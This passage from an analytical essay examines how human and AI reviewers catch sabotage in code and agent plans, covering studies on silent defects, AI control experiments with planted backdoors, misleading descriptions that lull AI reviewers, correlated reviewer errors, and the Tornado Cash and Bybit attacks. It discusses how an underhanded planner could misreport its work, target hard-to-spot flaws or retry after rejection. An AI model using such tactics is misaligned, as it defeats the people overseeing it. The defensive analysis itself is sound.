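In Chromium OS, reviewers caught flaws in bug fixes more often than in other changes. This is mildly reassuring because each malicious patch in the Minnesota study fixed a real bug, but the developers who wrote the Chromium OS fixes weren't trying to hide anything.

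### Supervising a coding agent

An AI agent's work is also harder to review because the agent usually presents it as finished and correct. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Several said they checked less once a system had done well for a while. Some checked only whether the result worked, and some realised afterwards that they had stopped paying attention.

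The researchers then gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, with a coding agent to help. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed an automatic check, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a "silent defect", meaning that it passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functionality.

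They found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they failed to fix, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had succeeded. The time they took was a much better guide to whether they had fixed a defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 on the others.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did something beyond the required check, so they don't seem to have been lazy, but they often did the wrong thing. In one task the agent had to calculate a customer's balance from charges and refunds, and its code ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero. Running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its work might not.

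In 35 of the 71 cases, participants ran a test or made some other check that could expose the defect. In 5 of these they saw the evidence but didn't realise what it meant, and in another 4 they recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it. Far more cases failed earlier, when participants checked something general or looked for a problem that wasn't there. A tool that runs more tests would help only if somebody chose the right tests.

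More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, possibly because people who often delegate work to agents get practice at delegating rather than at checking.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. The success rate on silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain part of the increase, but at least one participant became suspicious and thought "there might be a trap in the questions". The result is consistent with Wheeler's suggestion that training on examples could improve reviewers, though the experiment didn't separate the effects of training and suspicion.

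Reviewers' suspicion after a visible failure may fade once the agent does a task correctly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent did one task correctly in between. This comparison is weak because the 11 cases came from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. If the effect is real, people who review hundreds of harmless plans before a harmful one may be more likely to miss it.

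### A test of readability

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the question of readable plans. The researchers worked with Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that uses a web browser. It shows the agent's plan, each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Users found all this long and repetitive, so the researchers looked for a clearer way to present it.

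A first experiment compared three kinds of summary with 12 people, who judged whether the agent's answer to a question was right. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a short text with links to the evidence. The third, called a specification, listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Participants identified wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each kind of summary came with its own set of questions, which may explain part of the difference.

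People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps had seemed reasonable. That is a poor reason to accept a plan that might be underhanded, since a saboteur would also choose steps that seem so.

The researchers then built a new display around the specification and tested it on 12 new people, who all worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents. Each person judged four answers with a version of the original display and four with the new one. Two answers in each set were right and two were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the displays and the questions across participants. The agent used GPT-5, and the questions came from an existing set of web research tasks. Participants could use a browser freely and had about five minutes per question. They marked each answer correct or incorrect, then rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

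Both displays contained the agent's full record. The new display added a list of requirements, each with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Below these, it listed the agent's assumptions, such as its choice of the most common breed in a question about dogs. Clicking an item took the reader to the relevant text or screenshot, with the important part highlighted.

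| Result | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to judge an answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when catching a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |
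| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The counts in the table are derived from the percentages and averages that the paper reports. People caught no more errors with the new display than with the original. Accuracy was slightly higher only because, with the new display, people accepted the two right answers that people rejected with the original.

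The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original display, people were much less confident when they wrongly accepted an answer than when they rightly accepted one (3.64 against 5.05). A company could have used this difference by asking for a second opinion whenever a reviewer felt unsure. With the new display, people were about equally confident in both cases.

These results are uncertain because the experiment had only 12 participants. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report effects as Hedges' g, which measures a difference in standard deviations. The effect on accuracy was 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the effect could be anything from a moderate loss to a large improvement. The effect on the time to catch a wrong answer was −0.65, with an interval that included zero. Confidence in wrongly accepted answers rose by 0.85, with an interval from 0.01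 to 1.88, which barely excludes zero.

Two features of the design probably made the new display look less useful than it might be. Because participants had a browser, many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. The researchers also wrote the lists by hand from the agent's reasoning, so when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. The researchers suspect these ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence.

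The experiment tested a clearer account that still relied on what the agent reported. A static check would test whether a plan meets a requirement without relying on the agent's report, so its ticks would deserve more trust. The experiment provides little evidence about such checks, but it suggests that better presentation alone won't expose a planner that misreports its work. Participants also judged finished runs, while people approving a plan have less evidence because nothing has happened yet.

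There is less evidence on people who review plans in advance. According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, *Plan-Then-Execute*, a 2025 study by He and colleagues, found that involving users in planning doesn't lead them to trust an agent appropriately. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at one company, and found that planning together with the agent had become one of their main forms of oversight. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) draw on those interviews in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and write that developers treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. An agent that showed reviewers one plan and carried out another would exploit that assumption.

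### How much detail a plan should show

Magentic-UI also lets users read and change a plan before it runs. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people to use it for several tasks in the first of their three studies. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets. Of the 12 completed attempts, 10 gave the wrong answer.

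The errors didn't obviously come from the plans. The most common error was that the agent estimated the price of a youth ticket when it couldn't find it. This happened in six attempts, and only three of the six users noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two people noticed. One noticed because the agent asked, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

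A plan that says "find the ticket prices and compare the totals" is easy to approve, and it contains neither mistake. The planner could hardly have listed the mistakes, because nothing yet showed that a price would be missing. It could have included a rule for that case, such as stopping to ask the user, but a plan with a rule for every missing price, changed web page and doubtful source would soon be too long to read.

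The storage plan has the same problem. Its short version has three steps, but writing out every action for all 40 folders produces 120. If each action has three parameters, such as a source, a destination and a retention period, the reviewer must check 360 values, and a single wrong one could lose the records. At five seconds per value, the check takes half an hour, and few people would stay attentive for that long.

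A plan language can reduce this burden by letting a plan state the three actions once and apply them to a list of 40 folders, so the retention period appears in only one place. The plan is then both complete and short, which an agent's record of its actions usually isn't. This works for values that repeat, but a reviewer could still miss a folder that doesn't belong in the list.

Another option is to let the reader start with a summary and open the details as needed. Participants asked for this, and the new display provided it, but people still caught only 13 of 24 wrong answers. They often checked the parts they could be sure about, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. One participant expected to check only some of the requirements in everyday use because there were so many.

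Asking the user about every uncertain choice would bring back the approval fatigue that whole-plan review is meant to relieve. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of automated systems also weakens the skills a supervisor needs. Users of Magentic-UI welcomed questions from the agent, but some preferred to get them all at once.

It seems better to let software check every value and show people only the ones that need a decision. A checker could list each value that the planner chose and the user never specified. That list would have included the family's place of residence if the plan had recorded it. The checker should make the list itself, because an underhanded planner could fill its own list with harmless assumptions. The list will still be long for a complicated task, and shortening it requires a rule for which values matter. If the company didn't think to include retention periods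 in that rule, the checker will leave out the 30 days.

### From accidental flaws to deliberate ones

These studies mostly measured how well people find mistakes that nobody tried to hide. Even the planted flaws were meant to be typical. The catch rates could overstate how often reviewers would catch sabotage, because a saboteur can choose a flaw that reviewers are unlikely to see.

In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed 39% of silent defects overall, but the rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. The average is a fair guide for an honest agent, because some of its mistakes are easy to catch and others are hard. A saboteur that knew which task was hardest could target it, so the relevant rate would be 8%. It could also add a convincing explanation, as many contest entrants did.

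However, choosing the best hiding place isn't easy. The researchers designed all these defects and tested them on people beforehand, but still didn't learn that some would be so much harder to spot than others. A planner would need to know its reviewers well, or have some way to rehearse, to do much better.

A saboteur gains a more straightforward advantage from repeated attempts. If reviewers catch 39% of harmful plans and treat each one they catch as an honest mistake, they have only about a 6% chance of catching three in a row. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody grows suspicious after the first two. Keeping a record of every planner's rejected plans helps reviewers notice repeated attempts.

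The catch rates for unwarned reviewers could also be too low, because people who expect sabotage read differently. A single instruction to look for security problems raised the catch rate for the password leak from 3% to 46%, and companies that worry about underhanded plans would surely tell their reviewers what to look for.

But the warnings in these experiments were always true, and they came just before the flawed code. A reviewer at a company might hear the same warning every morning and then read harmless plans for months. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating supervisors, training them to recognise fatigue and building deliberate pauses into the software. A company could also insert test plans with known flaws to keep reviewers alert and measure how many flaws they catch. An AI reviewer could check every plan equally closely without fatigue, but it would also need to catch enough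 of the flaws.

A general warning also works best for flaws that reviewers already know how to recognise. After learning that their code contained a vulnerability, 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked quantity did. A more specific question, such as what would happen if the quantity were negative, would probably have helped most of the other 45. Anyone who thought to ask that question could also have written a static check for the flaw.

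## Experiments on AI reviewers of malicious code

AI reviewers don't get tired, and a company can afford to run several on every change. Large experiments on them are also cheap, so researchers have tested them on many more planted flaws than they have human reviewers. The experiments below used code rather than plans, and some of what helped the reviewers, such as running the code, has no easy equivalent for a plan.

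### Catch rates

*CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI reviewers on 1,088 malicious changes to 14 widely used open-source libraries. Every change contained a memory error that an attacker could exploit. The reviewers were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol. Each could search the project, run code and edit files. They were told that most changes are safe and were asked to reject and repair any change with an exploitable memory error.

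After each review, separate software tested the code the reviewer had left by running a program designed to trigger the flaw. The review counted as a catch if the program no longer caused a crash, regardless of what the reviewer reported. Breaking the build, silencing the error reports or undoing the whole change didn't count.

By this measure, Sonnet 5 caught 85% of the malicious changes, Opus 4.8 caught 88% and GPT-6-Sol caught 91%. These rates are well above most of the human rates in the previous section, though the tasks were very different. The next table shows how often the flaw survived. The figures for single changes combine two groups that the paper reports separately.

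| Reviewer | Survived, single changes (661) | Survived, long histories (427) | Survived, all (1,088) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 8% | 24% | 14.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 7% | 17% | 10.9% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 3% | 19% | 9.2% |

In a long history, the reviewer had to examine between 50 and 199 changes at once, nearly all of them honest work by human developers. The single changes involved different tasks, which may have been easier. To isolate the effect of length, Yang and colleagues had Sonnet 5 review 143 of the long histories twice, once in full and once with only the malicious edits and the later changes that depended on them. The final code was identical both times. Sonnet 5 caught 90% of the attacks in the short versions and 80% in the full ones.

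A large amount of honest material can hide a flaw from an AI reviewer, even though the reviewer doesn't get bored, which is a good reason to keep plans short. But the researchers made the short version that Sonnet 5 was given by leaving out changes they knew were harmless. A company can't do this because it doesn't know in advance which changes are harmless.

The reviewers' ranking also depends on the code. In a smaller test on the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox, Sonnet 5 caught 93 of 106 malicious changes and GPT-6-Sol caught 85.

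All these results are for one kind of flaw, which the reviewers knew to look for. AI reviewers do much worse when the flaw could be almost anything. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tests them on ordinary defects from real projects, and the best reviewer found only about a third of them. In AI control experiments, researchers tell a model to sabotage its own work, for example by planting backdoors. In one such study, *CTRL-ALT-DECEIT*, Ward, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) found that AI monitors were good at detecting sabotaged code but perhaps not reliable enough for high-stakes uses.

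### What the reviewers read and ran

Yang and colleagues also examined the records of what each reviewer did. The table shows the share of reviews in which the reviewer behaved in each way, first for missed flaws and then for caught ones.

| Behaviour | Sonnet 5 (missed / caught) | Opus 4.8 (missed / caught) | GPT-6-Sol (missed / caught) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw a malicious line (long histories only) | 38% / 0% | 11% / 0% | 36% / 0% |
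| Ran no code | 16% / 2% | 43% / 25% | 0% / 0% |
| Wrote no test input of its own | 60% / 27% | 74% / 65% | 52% / 15% |
| Ran the project's own tests | 27% / 19% | 14% / 7% | 57% / 33% |

The first row is the most surprising, since a computer can easily read every line. In more than a third of their misses in long histories, Sonnet 5 and GPT-6-Sol never displayed any of the malicious lines. Simple software could prevent this by blocking a verdict until the reviewer has opened every changed line. But reading wouldn't be enough, because when Opus 4.8 missed a flaw, it had usually read the change that contained it.

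Running code seems to help reviewers a lot. In one group of single changes, Opus 4.8 caught about 70% of the flaws when it ran no code and 94% when it did. This doesn't prove that running code caused the difference, because a reviewer is more likely to test code that already looks suspicious to it. To find out, researchers would have to choose at random when the reviewer may run code.

Reviewers who wrote their own test input caught more flaws. Those who ran the project's existing tests missed more, and the tests passed in most of those misses. Similarly, many of the developers' extra checks in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues couldn't have exposed the defect.

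Reviewers of plans usually can't do the equivalent of running the code, because the purpose of the review is to decide whether to carry out the plan. A company could try the plan on a copy of its systems, but the copy has to behave like the real systems for long enough. An AI reviewer that tested the storage plan for an afternoon would find every record safe in the archive, since the archive erases nothing until day 30. So we should expect catch rates for plans to be closer to those of reviewers that only read the code, unless somebody builds a good simulation.

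### Blocking a change for the wrong reason

GPT-6-Sol let the fewest flaws through in CyberDual. In 79% of its misses, it rejected the change but then repaired the wrong code. In about nine out of ten of those cases, it never mentioned the malicious code in its report. The two Claude models mostly failed by approving the change.

If a project threw away every change that GPT-6-Sol rejected, far fewer malicious changes would get through, only about 2%. But a reviewer that found fault with every change would let none through, and Yang and colleagues didn't test how often GPT-6-Sol rejects harmless changes.

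Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, examined whether a reviewer that blocks a change also names the real flaw. They tested CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer with more than 300,000 installations, on 31 changes with known security flaws. They call these changes malicious, but all 31 come from the histories of real software projects, so the developers who wrote them probably made honest mistakes.

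CodeRabbit blocked 24 of the 31 but identified the real flaw in only 16. In one case, a change let users in one project open saved work from another, because nothing checked who owned it. CodeRabbit blocked the change but complained about an unrelated problem with how the web page displayed secrets. A developer who fixed that problem and resubmitted the change would have left the ownership check missing.

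A reviewer of plans needs to identify the actual problem whenever the planner may revise and resubmit. A company that discards a blocked plan for good doesn't need to know exactly what was wrong with it, but most companies will want the work done and will ask for a corrected version. If the reviewer named the wrong problem, the corrected version will still do the harm, and the reviewer may now find nothing to object to.

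CodeRabbit had the most trouble with omissions, such as a missing ownership check. It blocked 9 of the 14 changes with omissions but named the missing check in only 3. It also identified none of the 7 flaws whose evidence was in files the change didn't touch, compared with 16 of the other 24. Plans can have omissions too, even when no line is wrong. The storage plan, for example, lacks a step to find out how long the archive keeps its contents.

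Chen and colleagues built their own reviewer, PRGuard, to deal with this. Ordinary software first collects related code from the rest of the project, including similar functions that do have the check. An AI model then proposes specific flaws, and a separate run of the model tests each proposal against the collected code. A fixed rule turns the results into a verdict. Using the model DeepSeek v4-pro, PRGuard blocked 22 of the 31 changes. It also named the real flaw in 22, though not exactly the same ones.

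That comparison favours PRGuard somewhat, because another version of it had discovered 12 of the 31 flaws. A fairer test used 12 different changes in which a check was missing. When the AI models saw only the changed lines, one blocked a single change, for the wrong reason, and the other blocked none. With the full system, they blocked 6 and 5 respectively, which is still no more than half. The improvement shows that a reviewer can do little with the text of a change alone.

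Even a reviewer with access to everything can still miss flaws. Chen and colleagues let OpenAI's Codex agent search whole projects freely. It named the flaw in three of the four cases where the evidence was in the changed files. In the three cases where the evidence was in comparable code elsewhere in the project, it named none of the flaws, although it blocked four of the six runs. It apparently needed help choosing what to compare. *Catching Infrastructure Sabotage When Coding Agents Are Insider Threats* reports that an AI reviewer of configuration changes missed less than a third as much sabotage, at the same false alarm rate, when ordinary software also gave it a structured summary of how each change affected security.

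This is probably the best evidence so far that a structured format helps AI reviewers. The summary came from software that examined the configuration, not from the agent that proposed the change. Who fills in the format matters a lot, as with the lists of assumptions that people used in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.

CodeQL, a standard static-analysis tool, did worse than any of the AI reviewers. Its ready-made security rules applied to 21 of the 31 changes and found none of the real flaws. Those rules don't cover which customer may see which order in a particular shop. A specification would have to define that, and nobody had written one.

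### Hiding the author's explanation

AI reviewers usually read the title and description that the author wrote for a change, as well as the code. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) reports that tools such as CodeRabbit and PR-Agent give the model all of these. An honest description helps the reviewer understand the purpose of the change, but a malicious author can write one that makes harmful code seem safe.

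In *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*, Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) first measured how much reassurance about code affects an AI model's review of it. They showed four older models 247 files with known security flaws and 250 files in which developers had fixed the flaws. With a neutral question, GPT-4o-mini flagged 97% of the flawed files. When they told it in the question that the code was free of such flaws, it flagged less than 4%.

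The first figure overstated GPT-4o-mini's ability to detect flaws, so this result is less catastrophic than it looks. With the neutral question, the model also flagged 97% of the fixed files, so it could hardly distinguish flawed code from fixed code. The other three models had false alarm rates between 68% and 95%. The researchers checked the answers by hand and found that GPT-4o-mini had named the real flaw in only 31% of the flawed files.

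The hand-checked results show a more complicated effect.

| Model | Flawed files flagged (neutral → reassured) | Real flaw named (neutral → reassured) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% → 4% | 31% → 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68% → 9% | 20% → 5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% → 54% | 33% → 29% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% → 79% | 41% → 37% |

For DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reassurance mainly removed incorrect complaints. For the other two models, it also removed most of the correct ones. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites another study of eight models, which similarly found that such cues mostly change how readily a model flags code rather than how well it tells good code from bad.

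In the second part of their work, Mitropoulos and colleagues tested AI review products in current use on code changes that brought back old security flaws, with descriptions that defended the changes. GitHub Copilot, an assistant that a developer consults during a review, rejected 22 of 34 changes, approved 6 and gave unclear advice on the other 6. When the researchers told it to ignore the descriptions and look only at the code, it rejected the remaining 12 as well.

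Claude Code, reviewing by itself with the settings of 10 real projects, approved 16 of 17 such changes in at least one run. Without the description, it rejected 11 of the 16. When the researchers also told it to ignore any remaining comments from the author, it rejected 4 of the other 5, bringing the total to 15 of 16 (94%). The last flaw affected only unusual installations, and the reviewer missed it every time.

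The numbers are small, and both products have probably changed since. The researchers also didn't check whether reviewers reject harmless changes more often without a description. They might, because removing a line looks more suspicious when the reason isn't given.

It is less clear whether an instruction alone is enough. It worked for Copilot, but Claude Code still mentioned the author's comments in some reviews after the researchers told it to ignore them. *Trusting the Tool* describes a study in which withholding unverified comments protected reviewers better than telling them to be suspicious. It also mentions a test with 100 samples in which misleading comments had no significant effect on the most capable models, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

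Still, withholding the explanation is the safer choice, and it should be easier for plans than for code. In a formal plan language, software can remove every comment without affecting what the plan does. The reviewer needs to know the plan's purpose, but it can learn this from the user's original request. In the storage case, the reviewer would see the company's request to cut its storage bill and the list of steps, but not the planner's argument that the archive is safe.

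### Why misses can't be multiplied

Running several reviewers seems to be an easy way to catch nearly everything. The flaws in CyberDual survived Sonnet 5 in 14.3% of cases, Opus 4.8 in 10.9% and GPT-6-Sol in 9.2%. If the reviewers' misses were independent, the share that survived all three would be

0.143 × 0.109 × 0.092 ≈ 0.0014,

or 0.14%. That is one or two of the 1,088 changes. In fact 28 survived all three, which is 2.6%, or about 18 times as many.

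One possible reason is that some flaws are harder than others for every reviewer to catch. Suppose 90% of malicious changes are so easy to spot that no reviewer misses them, and the other 10% are so hard that each reviewer independently misses half. Each reviewer then misses 5% overall. Multiplying the three miss rates would give 0.0125% as the share that gets past all three reviewers, but the true share is 10% × ½ × ½ × ½, or 1.25%. That is 100 times as many, even though the reviewers have no weakness in common.

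The other possible reason is that reviewers built in similar ways make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models from the same developer are more likely to agree on a wrong answer, and so are more accurate models. The second finding suggests that reviewers' mistakes may become more alike as the reviewers get better.

CyberDual offers some evidence about which reason matters more. Its results cover three groups: easier single changes, harder single changes, and the long histories. If misses were independent within each group, all three reviewers would have missed about 4 changes in total. So differences between the groups explain little of the excess, and the rest must come from differences within the groups or from shared blind spots.

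In the harder group of single changes, the two Claude models missed mostly the same flaws. Yang and colleagues measure this overlap with Cohen's κ, which is 0 if two reviewers agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree, and it was 0.69 for the Claude models. In the long histories, no pair of reviewers scored above 0.24, so even a second Claude model caught some of the flaws the first had missed.

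A reviewer from a different company helped more, but less than its overall catch rate suggests. GPT-6-Sol caught 91% of all malicious changes but only 69% of those that Sonnet 5 missed. Using both would let through about 4% of malicious changes, compared with 1.3% if their misses were independent.

Similar results appear in other tasks. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested four AI reviewers on 234 problems that human reviewers had raised in non-malicious code changes. A coding agent revised the code following each AI reviewer's comments, and a prepared test checked whether the revision solved the problem. Each reviewer's comments led to fixes for between 20% and 32% of the problems. Comments from at least one reviewer led to a fix for 41.5%, compared with about 69% if the reviewers' successes had been independent.

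Adding many more reviewers may help very little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI models judged the same items in a task unrelated to code review. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to only about two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, but if their errors had been independent, there would almost certainly have been no such items.

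This weakens the earlier argument that five independent checks, each catching half of all bad plans, would let only 3% through. It also makes Drexler's demand for diverse critics harder to meet than it sounds, because critics from different companies can still have trouble with the same plans. A formal check may add more than a fourth AI reviewer would, because it fails for different reasons. Its own blind spots are in the specification and the environment model, where people can look for them.

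### Repeated attempts

Repeated attempts can defeat even a reviewer with a high catch rate. If a reviewer catches 90% of malicious plans and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or about 65% for ten attempts. With a 99% catch rate, the chance for ten attempts is still almost 10%.

Real attempts aren't independent. If a planner keeps proposing a kind of harm that the reviewer is good at spotting, the tenth attempt is as unlikely to succeed as the first. But a planner that learns from each rejection can do better than the formula predicts.

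AI reviewers' verdicts also depend partly on chance. Chen and colleagues ran PRGuard twice on the same 44 changes, and with one of its models the verdict changed for as many as a quarter of them. A planner might therefore get a rejected plan approved by resubmitting it. A company can prevent this fairly easily by storing each rejected plan and refusing identical ones, but slightly different versions are harder to recognise.

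Stopping the planner after its first rejection helps much more. A planner with a 90% chance of being stopped at each attempt then gets a harmful plan through only if its first attempt succeeds, so its chance falls from 65% to 10%. But this also stops honest planners. If the reviewer wrongly flags 1% of harmless plans, an honest planner that submits 100 of them has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

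### False alarms

In the earlier example, where 1 plan in 1,000 was malicious, a 5% false alarm rate produced far more false alarms than catches. Cutting the rate to 1% reduces the false alarms, but they still far outnumber the catches. Out of 100,000 changes, 100 are malicious, and a reviewer with a 90% catch rate flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless ones, which is 999. Of the 1,089 flagged changes, 90, or about 8%, are malicious.

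Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper say in *When an AI agent came knocking* that the software company Datadog receives nearly 10,000 proposed changes a week. At the rates above, its staff would get about 109 warnings a week, 9 of them real. After rejecting ten false warnings in a row, people may not check the next one carefully.

PRGuard's measured false alarm rates are higher than 1%. It wrongly blocked 5 of 50 harmless changes (10%) with one AI model and 4 (8%) with another. At those rates, only about 1% of the flagged changes in the example would be malicious. That figure is probably too low, because the 50 harmless changes were all security fixes, which are easier to mistake for something dangerous than spelling corrections are. CodeRabbit blocked none of the 6 harmless changes that Chen and colleagues gave it, but six is far too few to establish a low false alarm rate, since a reviewer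 that wrongly blocks 39% of harmless changes would still have a 5% chance of passing all six.

Reviewers can usually catch more problems by making more comments. In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that AI reviewers designed to find every hidden problem also raised many spurious ones. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Code solved the most problems and made about 7 comments per change, while Codex solved the fewest and made about 2. The researchers judged 84% of a sample of comments from the four reviewers to be useful, so at least some of the extra comments were useful. But even useful comments about style or structure take time to read, and they can make a warning about sabotage easier to miss.

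Adding reviewers increases false alarms if any one of them can block a change. Three reviewers who each wrongly block 1% of harmless changes could together block almost 3%. A company could instead require all three to agree before blocking a change, but it would then miss every malicious change that any one of them missed. Yang and colleagues recommend a second reviewer from another company, but acknowledge that they didn't measure how many more false alarms this would cause.

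Datadog says its own AI scanner detected every malicious change in a collection of known attacks, with "minimal false positives". Known attacks are the easiest kind to prepare for. But the company has also run the scanner on all its proposed code changes for months, which should reveal false alarms much better than a test with 50 examples.

For half of the warnings in the example to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%. Showing that a reviewer's rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless examples with no false alarms. A reviewer with no false alarms in 50 trials could still have a true rate of almost 6%. For plans, a company could get most of these examples from its own records, using old plans that it carried out without trouble.

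## Blockchains, kernels and verified software: the record of checkable formats in use

The experiments on human and AI reviewers used ordinary code, which can do almost anything. Some systems already run only instructions that a machine has limited or checked, and several of them have protected real money and data for years. Attackers have had good reason to look for gaps in them, so the record of these systems is a harder test of the proposal than an experiment with volunteers.

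### A fee on every step

The languages for Ethereum contracts have ordinary loops, so a programmer can write a contract that never finishes. Secureum's *Gas Metering* points out that a laptop user can kill a program that hangs. Nobody can do this on Ethereum, where thousands of computers have to run the same contract and agree on the result.

Ethereum therefore charges for each instruction in units of "gas". Whoever sends a transaction sets the most gas it may use. *Ethereum*, the platform's formal definition, requires the computers to stop before any instruction that costs more than the gas left. Every instruction that lets a program continue costs something, so an endless loop must eventually run out of gas. If the sender allows 100,000 units and each turn of a loop costs 500, the loop can't run more than 200 times. When the gas runs out, the computers undo everything the transaction did,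 but the sender still pays the fee. According to the documentation for Avalanche, another blockchain, such a limit keeps an endless loop from hanging the whole network.

No Ethereum contract can run forever, and no transaction can leave half its changes in place. Cancelling half-finished work would be useful for plans too, but Ethereum can do it only because all the changes are entries in its own records, and a step such as sending an email can't be cancelled that way.

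Unlike a restricted language, gas gives no way to know beforehand whether a program will finish its work. A contract that pays every member of a growing list in one transaction works until the list gets too long, and then runs out of gas every time.

Otherwise the limit does little for safety, because sending somebody's savings to a thief takes the same few steps as sending them to the right person. The winning entries in the Underhanded Solidity Contest also ran under this limit.

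### The Tornado Cash vote

The closest real case to an underhanded plan happened in May 2023 at Tornado Cash, an Ethereum service that mixes users' payments so that outsiders can't trace them. Holders of its token, TORN, vote on changes to the service. Each proposal is a program that anyone can read before voting, and the voting system runs it if it gets enough votes.

An attacker submitted a proposal to Tornado Cash's voters, claiming that it used the same logic as an earlier, legitimate one (Behnke, 2023, *Explained*). Its stated purpose was to penalise participants who had cheated, according to Molly White, who covers cryptocurrency in a newsletter. The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance* reports that voters approved it on 20 May. But the attacker had added a function that wasn't in the earlier version, and used it to obtain 1.2 million votes.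 Legitimate voters had about 700,000 in total, so the attacker controlled every future decision.

*Be Careful What You Vote For* on DSHR's Blog (2023) compares the Tornado Cash vote to a California ballot proposition, where voters get a written description but vote on changes to the law. Reading the proposal's code would have helped, though it didn't yet contain the whole attack. An extra function in effect let the proposer replace the approved code after the vote, creating a mismatch between the code reviewed and the code executed. Voters couldn't have read the replacement, but they could have seen from the original code that a replacement was possible.

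The proposer said the logic was the same as before, so a simple automated comparison of the two programs would probably have exposed the extra function within seconds. That would have shown that the description was false, which is enough reason to reject a proposal even without proof that the function was harmful. BitMover's checksums exposed the 2003 change to Linux in much the same way, before anyone understood what it did.

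Nobody was responsible for making the comparison, though anyone could have made it. Ronghui Gu, a co-founder of the auditing firm CertiK, told Fortune (2023) that such proposals need audits but the industry had no practice of auditing them, partly because audits are expensive and slow down voting. Each voter also has little reason to spend an afternoon reading code when everyone else shares the benefit. A company that reviews an agent's plans can avoid this problem by making one person responsible for checking them.

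On 21 May, the attacker offered to give control back by submitting a second proposal, which would restore the earlier distribution of votes. Unchained reported that one community member said they "don't even have a choice" about it, since the attacker could outvote everyone. The proposal passed on 26 May by 517,000 votes to zero, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023).

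The attacker had taken 483,000 TORN, swapped most of it for another currency worth about $890,000, and kept TORN worth a further $160,000. Behnke values the same 483,000 tokens at about $2.2 million. The estimate depends on the date because the token's price fell by half after the attack. Nobody could undo the token sales, whereas the votes were entries in a contract and were easy to restore once the attacker cooperated.

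### What Bybit's signers saw

Voters on Tornado Cash could have read what they were approving, but in February 2025 employees of the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved an instruction that their screens didn't show.

Bybit kept much of its customers' money in a "cold" wallet, which is meant to stay offline except for occasional transfers. A contract controlled the wallet and required at least three people to approve each transfer, which they did through a website, Safe{Wallet}. On 21 February, they approved what looked like a routine transfer to another of Bybit's wallets. But their signing devices had received a different instruction, which replaced the code controlling the wallet with code written by the attackers, who then emptied the wallet. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) puts the loss at about $1.5 billion.

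In a statement published by the Safe Ecosystem Foundation, the Safe{Wallet} team said the attackers had taken over a developer's computer and used it to propose a "disguised malicious transaction". Outside researchers found no flaw in Safe's contracts or in the source code of its website.

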